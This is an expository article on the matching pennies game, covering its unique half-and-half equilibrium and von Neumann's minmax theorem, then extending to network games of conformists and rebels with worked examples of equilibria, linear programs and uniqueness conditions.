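# Matching pennies and its extension to networks and populations

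## The two-player game and its only equilibrium

Matching pennies is a two-player game in which one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. It is the simplest game of pure competition in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Teachers use it mainly to explain why a player may do best by choosing at random. Many real situations have the same structure. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, mention the penalty kick in soccer, where the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the ball goes and the kicker wants the opposite. They also mention business audits, where the manager hopes to be audited only when the books are ready and the auditor would rather catch a sloppy record keeper.

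Researchers have also studied the game on networks, where each player makes one choice that applies against several neighbours at once, and in large populations whose members meet at random. Some of these larger games contain only competitive pairs, while others also include pairs of players with the same goal. All of this work starts from the two-player game, which can be solved completely in a few lines of algebra.

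### Rules and best responses

Each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and both show their coins at the same moment. If the coins match, one player, the matcher, keeps both. If they differ, the other player, the mismatcher, keeps both. Each round therefore moves one penny from one player to the other. The matcher's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Mismatcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows tails |
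|---|---|---|
| Matcher shows heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Matcher shows tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The two numbers in every cell add up to zero, so a player can gain only what the other loses. Games with this property are called zero-sum games.

A pure strategy is a definite choice, here heads or tails. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most given what the other player is doing. Giocoli (2017), in *Nash Equilibrium*, defines a Nash equilibrium as a collection of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. Each strategy is therefore a best response to the others. A pair (s₁\*, s₂\*) is an equilibrium if u₁(s₁\*, s₂\*) ≥ u₁(s₁, s₂\*) for every strategy s₁ open to the first player, and the matching condition holds for the second. Nash introduced the concept in the one-page *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950), when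 he was a 21-year-old doctoral student. His definition allowed for any number of players and did not require their payoffs to sum to zero.

A pure equilibrium is one in which each player makes a definite choice. Matching pennies has none, because in each of the four cells exactly one player loses, and that player could win by turning their own coin over. If both players show heads, the mismatcher loses and would switch to tails. The matcher would then be losing and would switch to tails too. With both on tails, the mismatcher would go back to heads and the matcher would follow, returning them to where they began. This reasoning is about a single round and is not a forecast of play, though players who adjust their choices round after round can end up circling in a similar way.

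### The half-and-half equilibrium

The players can solve this problem by choosing at random. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the pure strategies, and each player tries to maximize the expected payoff. The Hungarian mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory of zero-sum games in the 1920s. He described a player who draws a number from an urn and plays the strategy with that number (Kjeldsen 2001, *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*). The player chooses only the proportions of the numbers in the urn. Even if an opponent learns these proportions, neither player can know the draw in advance.

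Let p be the probability that the matcher shows heads and q the probability that the mismatcher does. The matcher then expects

- from heads: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1
- from tails: −q + (1 − q) = 1 − 2q

and the mismatcher expects 1 − 2p from heads and 2p − 1 from tails. A player who uses both sides of the coin must expect the same from each, since otherwise it would pay to drop the worse side altogether. For the matcher this means 2q − 1 = 1 − 2q, which gives q = 1/2. For the mismatcher it means p = 1/2. Each equation fixes the *other* player's probability: the matcher's indifference determines how the mismatcher plays, and the mismatcher's indifference determines how the matcher plays.

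So the profile in which each player picks each action with probability 1/2 is an equilibrium. It is the only one. Suppose q is greater than 1/2 in some equilibrium. The matcher's only best response is then to show heads every time, so p = 1. The mismatcher's only best response to that is tails every time, so q = 0, which contradicts q > 1/2. If q is less than 1/2, the matcher always shows tails, the mismatcher always replies with heads, and q = 1, again a contradiction. Hence q = 1/2. The mismatcher is therefore mixing, which is a best response only if p = 1/2, since any other p makes one side of the coin strictly better.

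Against an opponent who plays heads and tails with equal probability, heads, tails and every mixture of them earn 0 on average, so neither player gains by randomising evenly. Each must still do so in equilibrium, because the opponent could profit from any other strategy.

Simonovits (2024), in *John von Neumann's game-theoretic legacy*, works through the same example and points out that averaging pennies assumes that gains and losses matter in proportion to their size, which may not hold when the stakes are very large. The assumption is harmless in matching pennies because each player faces only two possible results. Anyone who prefers winning to losing is indifferent between heads and tails when the opponent is equally likely to show either, however much they dread the loss.

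### What a player can guarantee

More than twenty years before Nash, von Neumann took a different approach to such games in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of parlour games", 1928). He looked for the result a player can guarantee, however well the opponent plays.

If the matcher must choose a pure strategy and the mismatcher learns it before playing, the matcher loses with either choice and so can guarantee a payoff of only −1. If the matcher instead learns the mismatcher's pure strategy, the mismatcher loses with either choice and can guarantee only that the matcher gets no more than +1. Because these two guarantees differ, pure strategies alone do not determine what the game is worth to either player.

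If the matcher plays heads with probability p and the mismatcher plays heads with probability q, the matcher's expected payoff is h(p, q) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and the mismatcher's is −h(p, q). If the mismatcher makes the best reply to p, the matcher gets −|2p − 1|, which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 0. If the matcher makes the best reply to q, the matcher gets |2q − 1|, which is lowest at q = 1/2, where it also equals 0. Each player can therefore guarantee an expected payoff of 0 by tossing a fair coin, and neither can guarantee more.

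Von Neumann proved that the two numbers meet in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies:

max over p of min over q of h(p, q) = min over q of max over p of h(p, q),

where p and q now stand for whole mixed strategies. This is the minmax theorem, and the common number is the value of the game. For matching pennies the value is 0.

Von Neumann also considered, for each player, the set of all strategies that give the best guarantee. Pairing any strategy from one set with any strategy from the other produces the value of the game, and in a zero-sum game these pairs are exactly the equilibria. In matching pennies each set contains only the even coin toss, which gives a second proof that the equilibrium is unique.

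Critics have called the minmax solution too defensive, Kjeldsen notes, because it is the best a player can do in the worst case. Half-and-half play guarantees an expected payoff of 0 against any opponent, but it gains nothing when the opponent favors one side. Suppose a mismatcher shows heads 60 percent of the time. A matcher who knows this and always shows heads expects 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 pennies a round, while a matcher who keeps tossing the coin still expects 0.

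Credit for the theory was once in dispute. The French mathematician Émile Borel published on such games in the early 1920s but did not prove the theorem, and in 1953 Maurice Fréchet argued that Borel, not von Neumann, had founded the subject. Von Neumann had stated in 1928 that he learned of Borel's notes only while correcting the proofs of his paper. Kjeldsen finds this believable because von Neumann presented his work in Göttingen in December 1926 and would hardly have waited until May 1928 to announce it in Paris if he had known of a rival there.

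### Pure competition and pure cooperation

Matching pennies is purely competitive because the two players rank the outcomes in opposite orders. No outcome is better than another for both of them, so they have nothing to bargain over. The opposite extreme is a game in which both players rank the outcomes the same way. Two such games differ from matching pennies only in the signs of the payoffs. They are the coordination game, in which both players want to match, and the anti-coordination game, in which both want to differ.

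| Choices | Matching pennies | Coordination | Anti-coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | +1, −1 | +1, +1 | −1, −1 |
| Both tails | +1, −1 | +1, +1 | −1, −1 |
| First heads, second tails | −1, +1 | −1, −1 | +1, +1 |
| First tails, second heads | −1, +1 | −1, −1 | +1, +1 |

Best responses cycle in matching pennies, but each of the cooperative games has two pure equilibria. In coordination, both players show heads or both show tails. In anti-coordination, one shows heads and the other shows tails. Each game also has a third and final equilibrium, in which both players show heads half the time. The earlier uniqueness argument explains the extra equilibria. If one player in the coordination game shows heads more than half the time, the other's best response is to show heads always, and the first player's best response is then to show heads always too. The same reasoning led to a contradiction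 in matching pennies, but here it leads to the equilibrium where both players show heads.

Half-and-half play is thus an equilibrium of all three games for the same arithmetical reason. In matching pennies, neither player can guarantee a higher expected payoff. In the coordination game, however, it is a poor result because the players match only half the time and expect 0, while either pure equilibrium would give each of them 1.

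When a cooperative game has several equilibria, the players also have to agree on which one they are playing. In Simonovits's example, drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and both conventions are equilibria, but a driver who keeps left and one who keeps right are not in equilibrium together. Zero-sum games do not have this difficulty, because combining strategies from different equilibria always gives another equilibrium.

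### When one payoff changes

If the matcher earns 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, and all other payoffs stay the same, the game is no longer zero-sum, because the matcher's 3 and the mismatcher's loss of 1 add up to 2. Most people would expect this change to make the matcher show heads more often.

In equilibrium the matcher still plays heads with probability p = 1/2, because the mismatcher's payoffs are unchanged and only that value makes the mismatcher indifferent. The matcher, who now gets 3 for matching on heads, expects 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. These are equal when q = 1/3, so the mismatcher reduces the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3. This equilibrium is also unique, by the same argument as before with 1/3 as the dividing line for q.

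The result surprises people because a larger reward for an action normally makes the action more common. If the mismatcher kept showing heads half the time, heads would earn the matcher 1 on average and tails 0, so the matcher would show heads every round. But a mismatcher who expected that would show only tails. Play can settle only when the mismatcher shows heads so rarely that heads earn the matcher no more than tails. The change raises the matcher's expected payoff from 0 to 1/3 a round, while the mismatcher's stays at 0.

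Goeree and colleagues explain the effect with a diagram of best responses. A higher payoff for one player shifts that player's curve sideways. The opponent's curve stays a horizontal line at 1/2, so the crossing point slides along it. They use a version by the economist Jack Ochs in which a win normally pays 1 and a loss pays 0. Raising one of the first player's winning payoffs from 1 to 4, and then to 9, leaves that player's equilibrium probability at 1/2. The opponent's probability of avoiding the cell with the raised payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.9. Ochs's subjects departed from this equilibrium by leaning towards the bigger prize.

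Once the payoffs stop adding up to zero, the matcher's equilibrium strategy no longer gives the best guaranteed payoff. A matcher who shows heads with probability 1/3 has an expected payoff of 1/3 whatever the mismatcher does. The equilibrium strategy, heads with probability 1/2, earns the same 1/3 if the mismatcher also plays the equilibrium, but only 0 against a mismatcher who always shows tails. In the original game, tossing the coin was both the equilibrium strategy and the safest one. Here a cautious matcher has some reason to show heads with probability 1/3 instead, though a matcher known to play that way would give the mismatcher a reason to change too. This matters in practice, since Goeree and colleagues think that most economic applications, including auditing, are better modelled as games that are not zero-sum.

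### One player with a coin, or many players without one

A probability of 1/2 can describe a single player or a large population. On the first reading, the player randomises to stay unpredictable. On the second, each member of the population makes a definite choice, and the probability is the share who choose heads. A matcher faces the same odds against a mismatcher drawn at random from a population in which half choose heads as against a single mismatcher who flips a fair coin.

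Simonovits calls the mixed equilibrium relevant only if people play the game many times or if many people play it. Nash also thought of the equilibrium in terms of many players. *The work of John F. Nash Jr. in game theory* (1996), a review of the 1994 Nobel seminar on his work, lists the mixed equilibrium "as a mass action phenomenon" among the ideas from his graduate years.

The arithmetic is the same on both readings, but they require different things of people. A lone player has to make choices that an opponent cannot predict. In a population, nobody has to randomise, because the equilibrium determines only how many people show each side, not which people do. A person can always show heads, provided that opponents cannot tell beforehand whom they are about to meet. That anonymity disappears when the same people face each other repeatedly, as they do on a network.

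### From two players to a network

A network consists of players and links between pairs of players, and two players who share a link are neighbours. In a network game, every link carries a two-player game. Each player makes one choice, uses it against every neighbour, and adds up the payoffs. The technical name is polymatrix game. *Graphical Potential Games* (2015) credits the concept to a 1968 paper by Janovskaja, and *Some coordination problems are harder than others* (2023) presents it as the simplest kind of network game. The single choice matters because if players could choose separately on every link, the two-player games would be unrelated, and the algebra above would already have solved them.

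On a network, the matcher becomes a conformist, who gains from making the same choice as a neighbour, and the mismatcher becomes a rebel, who gains from making a different one. In *Fashion, Cooperation, and Social Interactions*, Cao, Gao and colleagues (2012) define a conformist's payoff as the number of neighbours who made the same choice minus the number who made the other. A rebel's payoff is the negative of this. A conformist with two neighbours on heads and one on tails therefore gets 2 − 1 = +1 from heads and 1 − 2 = −1 from tails. Switching reverses the sign of a player's payoff, so a set of definite choices is a pure equilibrium exactly when nobody's payoff is negative. This means that each conformist agrees with at least half of their neighbours and each rebel differs from at least half.

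This model contains all three two-player games. A conformist and a rebel who share a link play matching pennies, a competitive pairing. Two conformists play the coordination game and two rebels play the anti-coordination game, both cooperative pairings. Cao, Gao and their co-authors call the model the fashion game, because some people think that what is popular is fashionable and others think that being different is. They trace it to H. Peyton Young in 2001 and Matthew Jackson in 2008, who proposed it independently. A plainer name is the conformist–rebel game. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* (Pei, Cao and Zhang, 2026) cites matching pennies to show that such a game may have no pure equilibrium. Its payoff counts the neighbours a player is pleased with, without subtracting the others. A player with d neighbours, k of them pleasing, therefore gets k instead of 2k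 − d, but the same choice maximises both.

Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026), in *Network games with heterogeneous players*, allow every player a different payoff table and prove that three types are enough when there are two actions: the two already introduced and the stubborn player, who never changes choice. For example, on a network, the matcher who earns 3 for a match on heads prefers heads when more than a third of the neighbours show heads, the same 1/3 as in the two-player game. With three neighbours, that means at least two must show heads. An ordinary conformist with the same three neighbours, plus a stubborn one who always shows heads, has the same best choice in every case. The equivalence holds for pure equilibria and the sequence of best responses, which is all the proof needs, but not for mixed equilibria.

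The half-and-half profile is also an equilibrium of every conformist–rebel game on a network, as Cao and colleagues observed in 2012. If every neighbour tosses a coin, heads and tails both earn an expected 0 on every link, so no conformist or rebel can gain by changing. Whether this profile is still the only equilibrium depends on who is linked to whom.

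## Networks in which every pairing is competitive

If every link in a conformist–rebel game is competitive, conformists have only rebels as neighbours and rebels have only conformists. The network is therefore bipartite, meaning that it has two sides with no links inside either one. The smallest example after the two-player game is a path of three players, with a rebel in the middle and a conformist at each end. In this game, the half-and-half profile is no longer the only equilibrium.

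### A rebel between two conformists

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two conformists show heads, and r the probability that the rebel does. Each conformist's expected payoff is (2pᵢ − 1)(2r − 1), as in the two-player game. The rebel must show the same side to both neighbours, so its expected payoff is −(2r − 1)(2p₁ + 2p₂ − 2).

As in the two-player game, the rebel plays heads with probability 1/2 in every equilibrium. If the rebel favored one side, both conformists would choose that side, and the rebel would then switch to the other. Against this even mix, the conformists are indifferent between heads and tails. But the rebel is willing to mix only if both sides give it the same expected payoff, so the conformists' probabilities of heads must satisfy p₁ + p₂ = 1.

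The equilibria therefore form a line, (p, 1/2, 1 − p), with p anywhere from 0 to 1. In the middle of the line, all three players toss fair coins. At one end, the first conformist always shows heads and the second always shows tails, while the rebel still tosses a fair coin. Every player's expected payoff is 0 at every point on the line.

This game already lacks two properties of two-player zero-sum games. First, strategies from different equilibria can no longer be combined freely. The first conformist always shows heads in one equilibrium, and the second always shows heads in the equilibrium at the other end of the line. If both use these strategies together, the rebel would switch to tails. Second, equilibrium strategies are no longer safe. A conformist who always shows heads loses a penny whenever the rebel shows tails, although flipping a fair coin would have guaranteed an expected payoff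 of 0.

### A linear program for the whole network

A linear program minimizes or maximizes a linear expression subject to linear constraints, and computers solve even large ones quickly. Economists and mathematicians have long used linear programs to find the equilibria of two-player zero-sum games. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *On a Network Generalization of the Minmax Theorem*, point out that this method also works on a star, a network whose only links connect one central player to each of the others. The central player assumes that each opponent will do as much damage as possible on its own link, and picks the strategy that minimizes the total damage.

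This reasoning fails on a triangle. In their example, player u plays matching pennies against v and w, while v and w play each other for much higher stakes in a game that rewards v for showing heads. Because the stakes against w are so much higher, v ignores the game with u. So u can win steadily against v and finish with a positive payoff, even though both of u's games are matching pennies, whose value is 0. The payoff a player can expect on one link therefore depends on what the neighbour has at stake on its other links.

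Bregman and Fokin (1998), in *On separable non-cooperative zero-sum games*, had already approached the general problem with linear programs, but their size grew exponentially. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, who discovered that work only after proving their own results, found a method that needs much smaller programs. They replace the network with a two-player zero-sum game between two representatives. Each representative names one member of the network and an action for that member, and the two collect whatever the named members would earn from each other. To keep the representatives from naming only the most profitable members, the method also has them play an enlarged version of rock-paper-scissors for high stakes, with the members' names as the choices. This side game forces both to name all members almost equally often. The actions they choose for each member then form a near-equilibrium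 of the network, which a final linear program turns into an exact one.

A more direct program came out of later work. Cai and Daskalakis (2011), in *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games*, credit Ozan Candogan with its simplest form, and Cai, Candogan and colleagues (2016), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, made it the centre of their treatment. Let y be a list of everyone's mixed strategies, and let uᵢ(s, y) be what player i expects from action s when the others play according to y. The program chooses y and one number wᵢ for each player so as to

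minimise w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, subject to wᵢ ≥ uᵢ(s, y) for every player i and every action s.

For a given y, the smallest allowed wᵢ is the best payoff that player i could attain against the others, which is at least as much as player i actually gets. Since the actual payoffs add up to zero, the sum of the best attainable payoffs cannot be negative. It equals zero only if every player is already getting the best attainable payoff, which is the definition of an equilibrium. An equilibrium exists by Nash's theorem, so the minimum is zero, and the solutions of the program are exactly the equilibria.

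Cai and colleagues thought it would be strange if a fact about a linear program depended on Nash's theorem, and they gave a second proof without it. Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. Here the dual's optimal value is at most zero because of the zero-sum property, and the original program's is at least zero by the argument just given.

The constraints are linear because each player's payoff is a sum over separate links, and each term contains only one neighbour's probabilities. If payoffs depended on three players at once, the constraints would contain products of unknown probabilities. With cooperative links, the payoffs no longer add up to zero, and finding an equilibrium becomes hard in general.

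On the path of three, the sum to be minimised is 2|2r − 1| + 2|p₁ + p₂ − 1|. It is zero exactly when r = 1/2 and p₁ + p₂ = 1, the answer found above by hand. The same calculation works for every conformist–rebel game with only competitive links. A player's best attainable payoff is the gap between the expected number of neighbours on heads and the expected number on tails. All these gaps must be zero, which gives a simple rule: *a profile is an equilibrium exactly when, for every player, the neighbours' probabilities of heads average 1/2.*

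### What the program implies

The solutions of a linear program form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. So any weighted average of two equilibria of a zero-sum network game is also an equilibrium, provided every player uses the same weights. Cooperative games lack this property. In the coordination game, both players showing heads is an equilibrium, and so is both showing tails, but each showing heads three quarters of the time is not.

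The program also makes equilibria easy to compute, because the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game. This was not obvious in advance, because a network of 100 players with two actions each has 2¹⁰⁰ pure profiles, far too many to check one at a time.

A mediator does not give the players new possibilities either. Suppose a mediator draws a whole profile at random, perhaps with correlated actions, and tells each player what to do. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by ignoring the advice and committing in advance to a fixed action. Cai and colleagues show that, in a zero-sum network game, the players' overall action frequencies in such an arrangement form an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The payoff from a fixed action depends only on how often each neighbour takes each action, not on how the neighbours' actions are correlated. The players' average payoffs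 under the mediator are therefore allowed values for the wᵢ, and because they sum to zero, they solve the program. The same result explains why the average play of many learning rules approaches equilibrium in these games.

### A ring of four players

Now arrange two conformists and two rebels alternately in a ring, so that each conformist has both rebels as neighbours and each rebel has both conformists. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rebels' probabilities of heads. The averaging rule gives one condition for each type:

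p₁ + p₂ = 1 and r₁ + r₂ = 1.

In these equilibria, p₁ determines what both conformists do, and r₁ determines what both rebels do. Each can be anything from 0 to 1, so the equilibria form a square with the half-and-half profile at its centre. At each corner of the square, one conformist and one rebel show heads with certainty, and the other two players show tails. Every player then matches one neighbour and differs from the other, for a payoff of 0, and would also get 0 by switching. The ring of four matching-pennies games therefore has four pure equilibria, although a single game has none.

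On the path of three, one conformist cannot move to a different equilibrium strategy alone, because if p₁ rises, p₂ has to fall. But the two conformists can move together while the rebel's strategy stays the same, and conformists can do this on every network with only competitive links. No two conformists share a link, so they never affect each other's payoffs, and a choice that is best for each conformist is also best for their total. The same is true of the rebels. The network is therefore equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game between a team of conformists and a team of rebels, and von Neumann's results apply to the teams. The conformists' strategies from one equilibrium and the rebels' strategies from any other together form an equilibrium. Equilibrium play also guarantees each team at least its equilibrium payoff in expectation, whatever the other team does. On the path of three, conformists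 who play p and 1 − p have a combined expected payoff of 0 for any strategy the rebel plays, because one gains what the other loses.

This argument requires two sides, and the players in some zero-sum networks cannot be divided that way. Cai and colleagues use a triangle in which each player tries to match one neighbour and differ from the other. Conformists and rebels cannot produce this pattern, since each has the same aim on every link. All three on heads is an equilibrium, and so is all three on tails. But taking one player's choice from the second equilibrium and the other two from the first does not give an equilibrium, because one of the players on heads loses on both links and could raise its payoff from −2 to +2 by switching.

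### Payoffs that differ between equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium. The conformist–rebel games considered so far keep this property. Each player can guarantee an expected payoff of 0 by flipping a fair coin, so nobody gets less than 0 in equilibrium. Since the payoffs add up to 0, nobody gets more either.

A single stubborn player is enough to change this. Cai and colleagues give an example which, after swapping the names of heads and tails for one player, is a path with a stubborn player at one end, a rebel in the middle and a conformist at the other end. The stubborn player always shows heads but wins and loses pennies as a conformist would. There is an equilibrium in which both the rebel and the conformist show tails:

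- The conformist matches the rebel and gets 1.
- The rebel has one neighbour on heads and one on tails, and gets 0 from either choice.
- The stubborn player fails to match and gets −1, but cannot do anything about it.

Since the rebel is indifferent, the rebel could also toss a fair coin. The conformist still has no reason to switch from tails, so this is also an equilibrium, but now all three players have an expected payoff of 0. The rebel's choice therefore determines whether a penny passes from the stubborn player to the conformist.

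The conformist's safe strategy in this game is to flip a fair coin, but the conformist does not do this in any equilibrium. If the conformist did, the rebel would show tails, because one of the rebel's neighbours would always show heads and the other would show heads half the time. The conformist would then do better to show tails too. On the path without a stubborn player, safe play could occur in equilibrium.

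Such cases depend on exact ties. Cai and Daskalakis note that the players' values are unique if the game is non-degenerate, which a small random change to the payoffs will normally ensure. If the stakes between the stubborn player and the rebel rise from 1 penny to 1.1, the rebel strictly prefers tails, and the conformist gets 1 in the only equilibrium. If the stakes fall to 0.9, the rebel tosses a fair coin, and the conformist shows heads 5 percent of the time and has an expected payoff of 0. Both changes break the tie, but the small difference between them, on a link that does not involve the conformist, changes the conformist's payoff by a whole penny.

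### Games that are zero-sum only in total

The linear program requires the payoffs of all the players to add up to zero, but the payoffs on each link do not have to. Cai and colleagues describe a security game between evaders, who each choose an exit, and inspectors, who each watch one exit in their own area. An inspector wins 1 for every evader who uses the watched exit, and an evader who gets away wins 1. The total across all players is always the number of evaders, but the total on each link varies. An evader and an inspector win 1 between them if the evader picks an exit in that inspector's area, and 0 otherwise.

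Bregman and Fokin had studied games of this wider kind, with pairwise links and a fixed overall total. Cai and Daskalakis proved that they are hardly more general than games in which every link has a constant total, because any such game can be rewritten so that each link's total is constant without changing any player's overall payoff in any profile. In the rewritten security game, each evader starts with 1, and an evader who is caught pays 1 to the inspector responsible. The payoffs are the same as before, but apart from the fixed starting sums, money now only passes from one end of a link to the other.

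The general method uses a restriction that the fixed overall total places on every link. Write T(a, b) for the two players' combined payoff on their link when one plays a and the other plays b. Then for any actions,

T(a, b) + T(a′, b′) = T(a, b′) + T(a′, b).

If the players outside this link keep their actions fixed, a player's switch from a to a′ changes the payoffs on that player's other links by the same amount whatever the neighbour on this link does. These changes cancel when the two sides of the equation are compared, and because the overall total is fixed, the link totals alone must satisfy the equation. The new payoffs follow from this. If i plays a and j plays b, player i receives T(1, b) minus j's old payoff, where 1 is i's first listed action.

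The restriction also implies that a conformist–rebel game is zero-sum in total only if every link is competitive. In the coordination game, the combined payoff is +2 on both matching outcomes and −2 on both mismatching outcomes, so the left side of the equation is 4 and the right side is −4. In anti-coordination, the signs are reversed. No arrangement of the rest of the network can compensate for a link of either kind.

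For other games, Cai and colleagues give a test for a constant total payoff that doesn't require adding up the payoffs in every profile. The total is constant exactly when no single player can change it by switching strategies. The effect of a switch on the total is linear in the other players' probabilities, so one small linear program for each possible switch finds the largest change it could cause.

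### When the equilibrium is unique

Two-player zero-sum games usually have only one equilibrium, and if the payoffs are drawn at random, the chance of more than one is zero. The economist Robert Aumann praised these games for giving one of the few sharp, unique predictions in the social sciences. *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games* (Bailey, 2024) shows that this uniqueness result does not hold for networks.

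Bailey mainly studies games in which a strategy is a list of unrestricted numbers instead of probabilities. Almost every zero-sum network game of this kind has a unique equilibrium if the players' lists contain an even number of entries in total and no player controls more than half of them. If either condition fails, no game in the class has a unique equilibrium. The payoffs can all be put into one square matrix A with K rows, where K is the total number of entries. Each player's gain is a neighbour's loss, so Aᵀ = −A, and therefore det A = det Aᵀ = (−1)ᴷ det A. If K is odd, the determinant is zero, so the equations for an equilibrium cannot have exactly one solution.

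A mixed strategy over two actions is set by one number, the probability of heads, so K here is the number of players. Bailey's result also holds for equilibria in which every player uses both actions with positive probability. With three players and two actions each, such an equilibrium is never unique in a zero-sum network game, whatever the stakes. On a three-player path, raising the stakes on one link tilts the line of equilibria but does not shrink it to a point.

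Xue and Bailey (2026), in *From Scalar Games to Unconstrained Network Zero-Sum Games*, describe the equilibria of the unrestricted games as the nullspace of the payoff matrix, meaning all lists x for which the matrix times x is zero. For conformists and rebels with only competitive links, this is equivalent to the averaging rule. Set xᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, so that 0 stands for a fair coin, +1 for heads and −1 for tails. A profile is an equilibrium when the x-values of each player's neighbours add up to zero. If a list other than all zeros satisfies this, scaling it down until every entry lies between −1 and +1 gives a second equilibrium. The half-and-half profile is therefore the only equilibrium exactly when the matrix is invertible.

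By this test, uniqueness requires equal numbers of conformists and rebels. Each rebel places one condition on the conformists' x-values, so if conformists outnumber rebels, there are more unknowns than conditions and a nonzero solution exists. The same holds with the types exchanged. Uniqueness can still fail when the numbers are equal, as in the ring of four.

In longer rings, each rebel has two conformist neighbours whose probabilities must add up to 1, so the conformists must alternate between p and 1 − p around the ring. With an even number of conformists, this works for any p. With three, the first conformist would have to play both p and 1 − p, so p must be 1/2. A ring of six therefore has only the half-and-half equilibrium, while a ring of eight has a square of equilibria like the ring of four.

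Small changes to the ring of four also restore uniqueness. Removing one link turns it into a path of four, where the player at each end has a single neighbour, who must toss a fair coin. Each of those neighbours in turn forces the end player next to them to do the same. Doubling the stakes on one link also works, because the rebels' x-values must then satisfy both 2x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 0, so both are zero. The conformists' values must satisfy the same pair of equations, so they are zero too.

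### When everyone can make a definite choice

The ring of four has pure equilibria, but the path of three has none. Pei and colleagues prove a condition that separates many such cases. They credit its two-action form to *Fashion and Homophily* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2018). Under that form, if every link joins a conformist to a rebel, a pure equilibrium can exist only if every player has an even number of neighbours. In any such equilibrium, half of each player's neighbours show heads and half show tails.

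The proof counts the links on which the two players agree. Let L be the number of links and M the number with agreement.

1. In a pure equilibrium each conformist agrees with at least half of their neighbours. Every link has exactly one conformist, so adding up over the conformists counts each link once and gives M ≥ L/2.
2. Each rebel agrees with at most half of their neighbours. Every link also has exactly one rebel, so adding up over the rebels gives M ≤ L/2.
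3. Hence M = L/2. If even one conformist agreed with more than half of their neighbours, M would be greater than L/2, and if even one rebel agreed with fewer than half, it would be smaller. Every player therefore agrees with exactly half of their neighbours.

A player with an odd number of neighbours cannot have them split equally between the two actions. Conversely, any profile that splits every player's neighbours equally is an equilibrium, since each player then earns the same from either action. The averaging rule leads to the same conclusion, because probabilities that are all 0 or 1 average 1/2 only if there are equally many of each. The counting proof has the advantage of extending to more actions. Pei and colleagues show that with m actions, each player's number of neighbours must be a multiple of m, and the neighbours must divide equally among the actions.

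A network of any size thus has no pure equilibrium if even one player has only one neighbour. Trees, which are connected networks without rings, have none because every tree has such players at the tips of its branches.

A network may have no pure equilibrium even if every player has an even number of neighbours. In the ring of six, everyone has two neighbours, and each pair of rebels has a conformist between them. In a pure equilibrium, one rebel in each pair would have to play heads and the other tails. This is impossible because three rebels cannot all differ from one another with only two actions.

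The condition becomes exact if every conformist is linked to every rebel. Everyone of the same type then faces the same opponents, so a pure equilibrium exists if and only if the numbers of conformists and rebels are both even. With 50 conformists and 51 rebels, there is none. Adding one rebel creates an equilibrium, with 25 conformists and 26 rebels choosing each side of the coin.

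## Networks that mix cooperative and competitive pairings

Most networks of conformists and rebels contain both cooperative links between players of the same type and competitive links between players of different types. In 2012 Cao and colleagues called this a horizontal hybrid of competition and cooperation. Each link is purely cooperative or purely competitive, whereas in most games every encounter involves both motives. Zhigang Cao and Xiaoguang Yang studied the model as a network extension of matching pennies in *The fashion game* (2014).

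The linear program of the previous section does not apply to networks that mix cooperative and competitive pairings, but many of these networks have pure equilibria where they would have none if every pairing were competitive.

### What cooperative links do to payoffs

With xᵢ again running from −1 (always tails) to +1 (always heads), player i's expected payoff is

uᵢ = εᵢ xᵢ × (the sum of the neighbours' x-values),

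where εᵢ is +1 for a conformist and −1 for a rebel.

If the x-values of each player's neighbours add up to 0, no player i can gain by changing xᵢ. The half-and-half profile meets this condition whatever the mixture of types. So does heads, heads, tails, tails in a ring of four, where every player has one neighbour playing heads and one playing tails. This profile is a pure equilibrium for all sixteen ways of assigning types to the four players. If all links are competitive, such balanced profiles are the only equilibria. Networks with cooperative links can also have equilibria in which some players strictly prefer their choice.

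A player who flips a fair coin still gets an expected payoff of 0 whatever the others do, so no player can be worse off in another equilibrium than in the one where everyone flips a fair coin. With cooperative links, some players may be much better off.

The total payoff of the network depends only on the cooperative links, because gains and losses cancel on the competitive ones:

total payoff = 2 × (sum of xᵢxⱼ over conformist–conformist links) − 2 × (sum of xᵢxⱼ over rebel–rebel links).

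In *Fashion game on graphs*, Shen and Lin study how to optimise the total. The formula splits this problem into two parts. Conformists do best on the links among themselves by all making the same choice, while rebels need to form two groups with as many links as possible between them.

A profile can maximise the total payoff without being stable. Suppose a conformist has three neighbours, one conformist and two rebels, none of whom has any other neighbour. The total reaches its maximum of 2 whenever the two conformists agree. But both rebels want to oppose the central conformist, who would then mismatch two of three neighbours and switch, so this network has no pure equilibrium.

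### A path with one cooperative link

The smallest connected network that mixes the two kinds of pairing and has a pure equilibrium is a path of three players. It can have a conformist at one end, a second conformist in the middle and a rebel at the other end. If the middle player shows heads, the end conformist's best response is heads and the rebel's is tails. The middle player then matches one neighbour and differs from the other, for a payoff of 0, and would also get 0 by switching to tails. No player can gain by switching, and the payoffs along the path are 1, 0 and 1. Turning over all three coins gives a second pure equilibrium.

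Without the end conformist, the other two would be playing ordinary matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. The end conformist has no link to the rebel and makes a pure equilibrium possible only by making up for what the middle player loses to the rebel.

The middle player is indifferent between heads and tails, but the choice affects both end players' payoffs. If the middle player alone switches to tails, the middle payoff stays at 0, while each end player's payoff falls from 1 to −1. More generally, the players are still in equilibrium if the end conformist stays on heads, the rebel stays on tails, and the middle player shows heads with probability b of at least 1/2. Each end player's expected payoff is then 2b − 1.

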